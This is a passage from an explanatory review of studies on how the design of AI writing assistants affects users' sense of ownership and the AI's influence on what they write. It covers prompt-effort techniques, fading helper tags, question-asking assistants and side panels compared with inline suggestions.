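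Arnold and Kim suggest measuring how much work a design leaves to the writer with an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output / entropy of the user's input

Entropy measures information in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a 60-word paragraph contains 300 bits. A writer who accepts or rejects the whole paragraph contributes at most one bit, so the ratio of the paragraph's information to the writer's contribution is at least 300. A writer who chooses each word from three equally likely buttons contributes about 1.6 bits per word (log₂ 3), or 95 in total, and the ratio falls to about 3. If the writer taps the first button 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, each choice contributes only about 0.6 bits and the ratio rises to about 9. The measure therefore reflects some careless tapping as well as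 the design of the buttons.

A low ratio shows that the writer made many choices, but the options may all have had the same slant. In Arnold and Kim's example, an imaginary Wikipedia editor is revising the introduction to an article about a book. After "presents", the buttons offer "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", all of which praise the book. The editor notices and types "a structured" instead, but a real editor in a hurry might pick the mildest of the three and think they had toned the sentence down.

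Only the researchers and a few others have tried these designs, so there is no evidence yet that they reduce the AI's influence on users. The testers found them useful for small edits but not for larger revisions. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could still tap through the suggestions uncritically, and that the suggestions might affect even careful users' opinions.

### Making short prompts harder to send

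Designers can also ask for effort before the AI has written anything. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested two ways of discouraging short requests to a chatbot. In one, people had to hold down the send button. In the other, they had to move a small slider up and down, like a pump. The effort shrank as the prompt approached 150 words. For a prompt of *w* words, up to that limit:

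holding time = 60 × (1 − *w*/150) seconds

slider movements = 225 × (1 − *w*/150)

A 15-word prompt therefore required 54 seconds of holding or about 203 movements. Users could send a 150-word prompt immediately. In the science-question experiment, users could not skip the forced pauses by writing more.

In the first experiment, 29 people used GPT-4.5 to write short stories that had to include three given nouns. In the second, 30 other people did the same, but one-sentence AI questions also appeared whenever they stopped typing for a second. These could be about how the relationship between the characters affects the story, for example.

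| Median | Ordinary button | Holding | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in prompt, no AI questions | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership (0–100), no AI questions | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Words in prompt, with AI questions | 19 | 155 | 151 |
| Ownership (0–100), with AI questions | 40 | 59 | 49 |
| AI questions seen | 4.5 | 22 | 23 |

Both techniques led to longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the increase. With the hold-down button in the first experiment, 16 of the 29 people still did not change the length of their prompt after first trying to send it. Only one of those prompts had reached 150 words, so the other 15 people waited instead of writing more.

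In the first experiment, the finished stories were also more similar to the prompts with the two techniques than with the ordinary button, with median similarities of about 0.37 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that more of each story came from the person's own plan. It is better evidence of reduced AI influence than a rating of ownership, but it is still indirect, because a long prompt may resemble a story more closely just by sharing more words with it.

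In the second experiment, the AI questions added more than 100 words to the typical prompt when sending took effort, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel suggest the questions may have affected how people thought about their stories. People saw about five times as many AI questions with the two techniques as with the ordinary button, presumably because they spent longer on the prompt. Someone who typed 155 words might have spent much of that time answering the AI's questions, so word count is a poor measure of how independent a person's ideas are.

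### Tags that fade, and questions that open

A tool can also let the writer decide whether to read a suggestion. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* describes a system in which AI helpers appear as small tags in a side panel, level with the cursor. Each tag shows only an emoji and a name, such as "Evidence Partner". If the writer keeps typing, the tag fades and disappears after 15 seconds. Clicking it opens a short description of what the writer seems to be doing, followed by a question. The writer can discuss the question with the helper or press a button to have the AI write text, which they can accept or undo.

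Sixteen employees of a large software company used the system for a week for writing they chose themselves. In 66 sessions, they saw 1,100 tags, or about one a minute.

| What made the tag appear | Ignored | Opened, no AI text requested | AI wrote text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All tags | 58% | 20% | 22% |

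Writers can hardly avoid reading grey text at the cursor before rejecting it, but if they ignore a tag, they never see the question behind it. If suggestions influence people partly by being read, this design should reduce that influence for more than half of the tags. Writers would still see the helper's name, and a tag labelled "Rebuttal Partner" might remind them to consider the other side.

The tags were less successful at getting people to do the writing themselves. Of the 459 that people opened, 244 (53%) ended with the AI writing text, and people accepted that text 84% of the time. Several participants worried that a writing button on every suggestion would encourage people to rely too much on the AI.

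A helper's question can also supply much of the answer. When a writer started writing about the training habits of elite tennis players, a helper asked how they might introduce an anecdote, such as one about Rafael Nadal's drills or Roger Federer's recovery routines. A writer who then describes Nadal's drills has typed every word but taken the example from the AI. Another participant, who got an unexpected idea about a software fault from a helper, seems to have felt ownership of it, saying that "it became like a kind of my idea".

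The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say the helpers may have shaped what writers noticed and how they framed problems. In a larger experiment, reported in *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts. Each person had an AI that asked questions, one that offered tips, one that rewrote their idea, an ordinary chatbot, or no AI.

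People who answered the AI's questions felt 0.57 standard deviations more ownership than those whose ideas the AI rewrote, and their ideas were 0.76 standard deviations more varied. Specialists in car innovation rated ideas developed with questions 0.36 standard deviations better than ideas from people without AI, and rewritten ideas 0.55 standard deviations better. Tips also left the final writing to people but did not significantly improve quality or ownership, so doing the writing themselves cannot fully explain the benefit of questions.

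The groups differed in other ways too. People in the rewriting group could enter only ten words before the AI took over, so the AI did most of the writing. A second experiment with 640 people gave every group the same limit of 15 words, and the researchers report that their conclusions held. The AI that asked questions also provided facts and analogies. One participant had suggested using car cameras for video calls, then switched to detecting threats after the AI mentioned that such cameras can see in infrared. This probably made the group's ideas more varied, but the AI had also clearly changed that person's direction. Varied ideas across a group show that the AI did not push everyone towards the same idea, but it may still have had a large influence on each person.

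### A full answer or an outline

An outline might also leave more of the thinking to the writer than a finished answer would. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment with 47 people, one task came with a written analysis of an O. Henry story, and the other came with bullet points for rewriting the story's final scene.

Across both tasks, people who saw the AI's text scored 0.092 on matching sentiment, compared with 0.040 without it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether sentences in a response and in the AI's text express the same sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) about the same aspects of the story. Most of the increase came from the written analysis. With the outline, the score rose from 0.011 to 0.036, and shared words, sentence structure and overall meaning did not change significantly.

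The full answer and the outline were used for different tasks, so the experiment can't show that outlines have less influence. Giving some people a full answer and others an outline for each task would show whether the task or the form of help made the difference.

People's own accounts point the other way. Judging by the published averages, 15 of the 24 people who saw the written analysis said they had used it, compared with 22 of the 23 who saw the outline. The outline was a plan for a scene in which a policeman discovers that his old friend is a wanted man, is torn between friendship and duty, and chooses "duty with compassion". Someone could follow that plan in their own words. The scene would then take its structure and moral from the AI but share little vocabulary with the outline's few bullet points, so a similarity score may miss this kind of use.

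The participants seem to have noticed this themselves. Of the 37 people who said they had used the AI's text, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording. Fifteen of all 47 participants said their ideas or content would have been different without the suggestion.

### Inline text or a side panel

Bhat and colleagues recommend side panels for ideas that could change the direction of a text. The closest test of this advice is *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for, either as a personal reflection or as a letter to someone. Half saw grey inline suggestions when they paused for about one second. The others saw questions in a side panel after 20 seconds without typing, or whenever they asked for one. GPT-4o wrote both the suggestions and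 the questions.

On a slider between "me" and "AI", people with the side panel gave themselves more credit for the text, but the effect was small (it explained about 2% of the variation) and did not appear on a separate ownership questionnaire. Ratings of control did not differ significantly. People with inline suggestions found their system easier to use but complained more often about interruptions (13%, compared with 6%).

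The researchers also had a language model score how much people revealed about themselves on a scale from 1 to 3. The two groups' scores were almost identical, at 2.77 and 2.73 for feelings, 2.59 each for thoughts and 2.92 each for personal information. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. They also measure only how deeply people wrote, so they could miss a change of topic. In one example, the panel asked how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby. Someone who had meant to write about the friend's help during an illness could write about the hobby instead and receive the same score.

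The comparison does not isolate the effect of placement, because the panel offered questions while the inline tool offered text, and the panel waited 20 times as long before responding to inactivity. People with inline suggestions could also ask for advice in the panel. Some participants may not have received the intended help, since 16% of the side-panel group and 11% of the inline group reported that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared. One person got questions too often, because the panel counted stopping to read one as inactivity and showed another.

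Even if writers felt more ownership with the side panel, that would not show that it influenced them less. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control even though the AI had determined which ideas they were considering. In Qin and colleagues' brainstorming experiment, ownership did not predict how closely people's ideas resembled the AI's. One participant in Bui and colleagues' study usually did not accept the inline text but said that "it spurred my thought process". A writer like that could type most of the words and still get the subject from the AI.

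No published experiment appears to have changed only the placement of a suggestion and measured how people frame what they write. The 2026 comparison of biased autocomplete with a list of arguments measured attitudes, but the list differed from the autocomplete in timing and content as well as position. It is therefore unclear whether side panels reduce influence. A panel that people can ignore without reading should expose them to fewer of the AI's ideas. But a panel has room for long replies, and in Lou and colleagues' study, people pasted much more text from the chat window than from comments next to the relevant passage.

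Researchers could test placement directly by giving two groups the same one-sided suggestions of about 20 words, after the same pause and with one key to insert them. One group would see each suggestion at the cursor and the other would see it in a panel. For both groups, accepted text should turn from grey to black to match the writer's own, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' editor, so that neither group has a lasting reminder of which words came from the AI. The researchers could then compare the topics and opinions in the finished texts with those in texts by people who had no assistant. They would also need eye tracking to measure how often people read the panel, because less influence there could mean either that people judged the suggestions more independently or that they had not looked at them.
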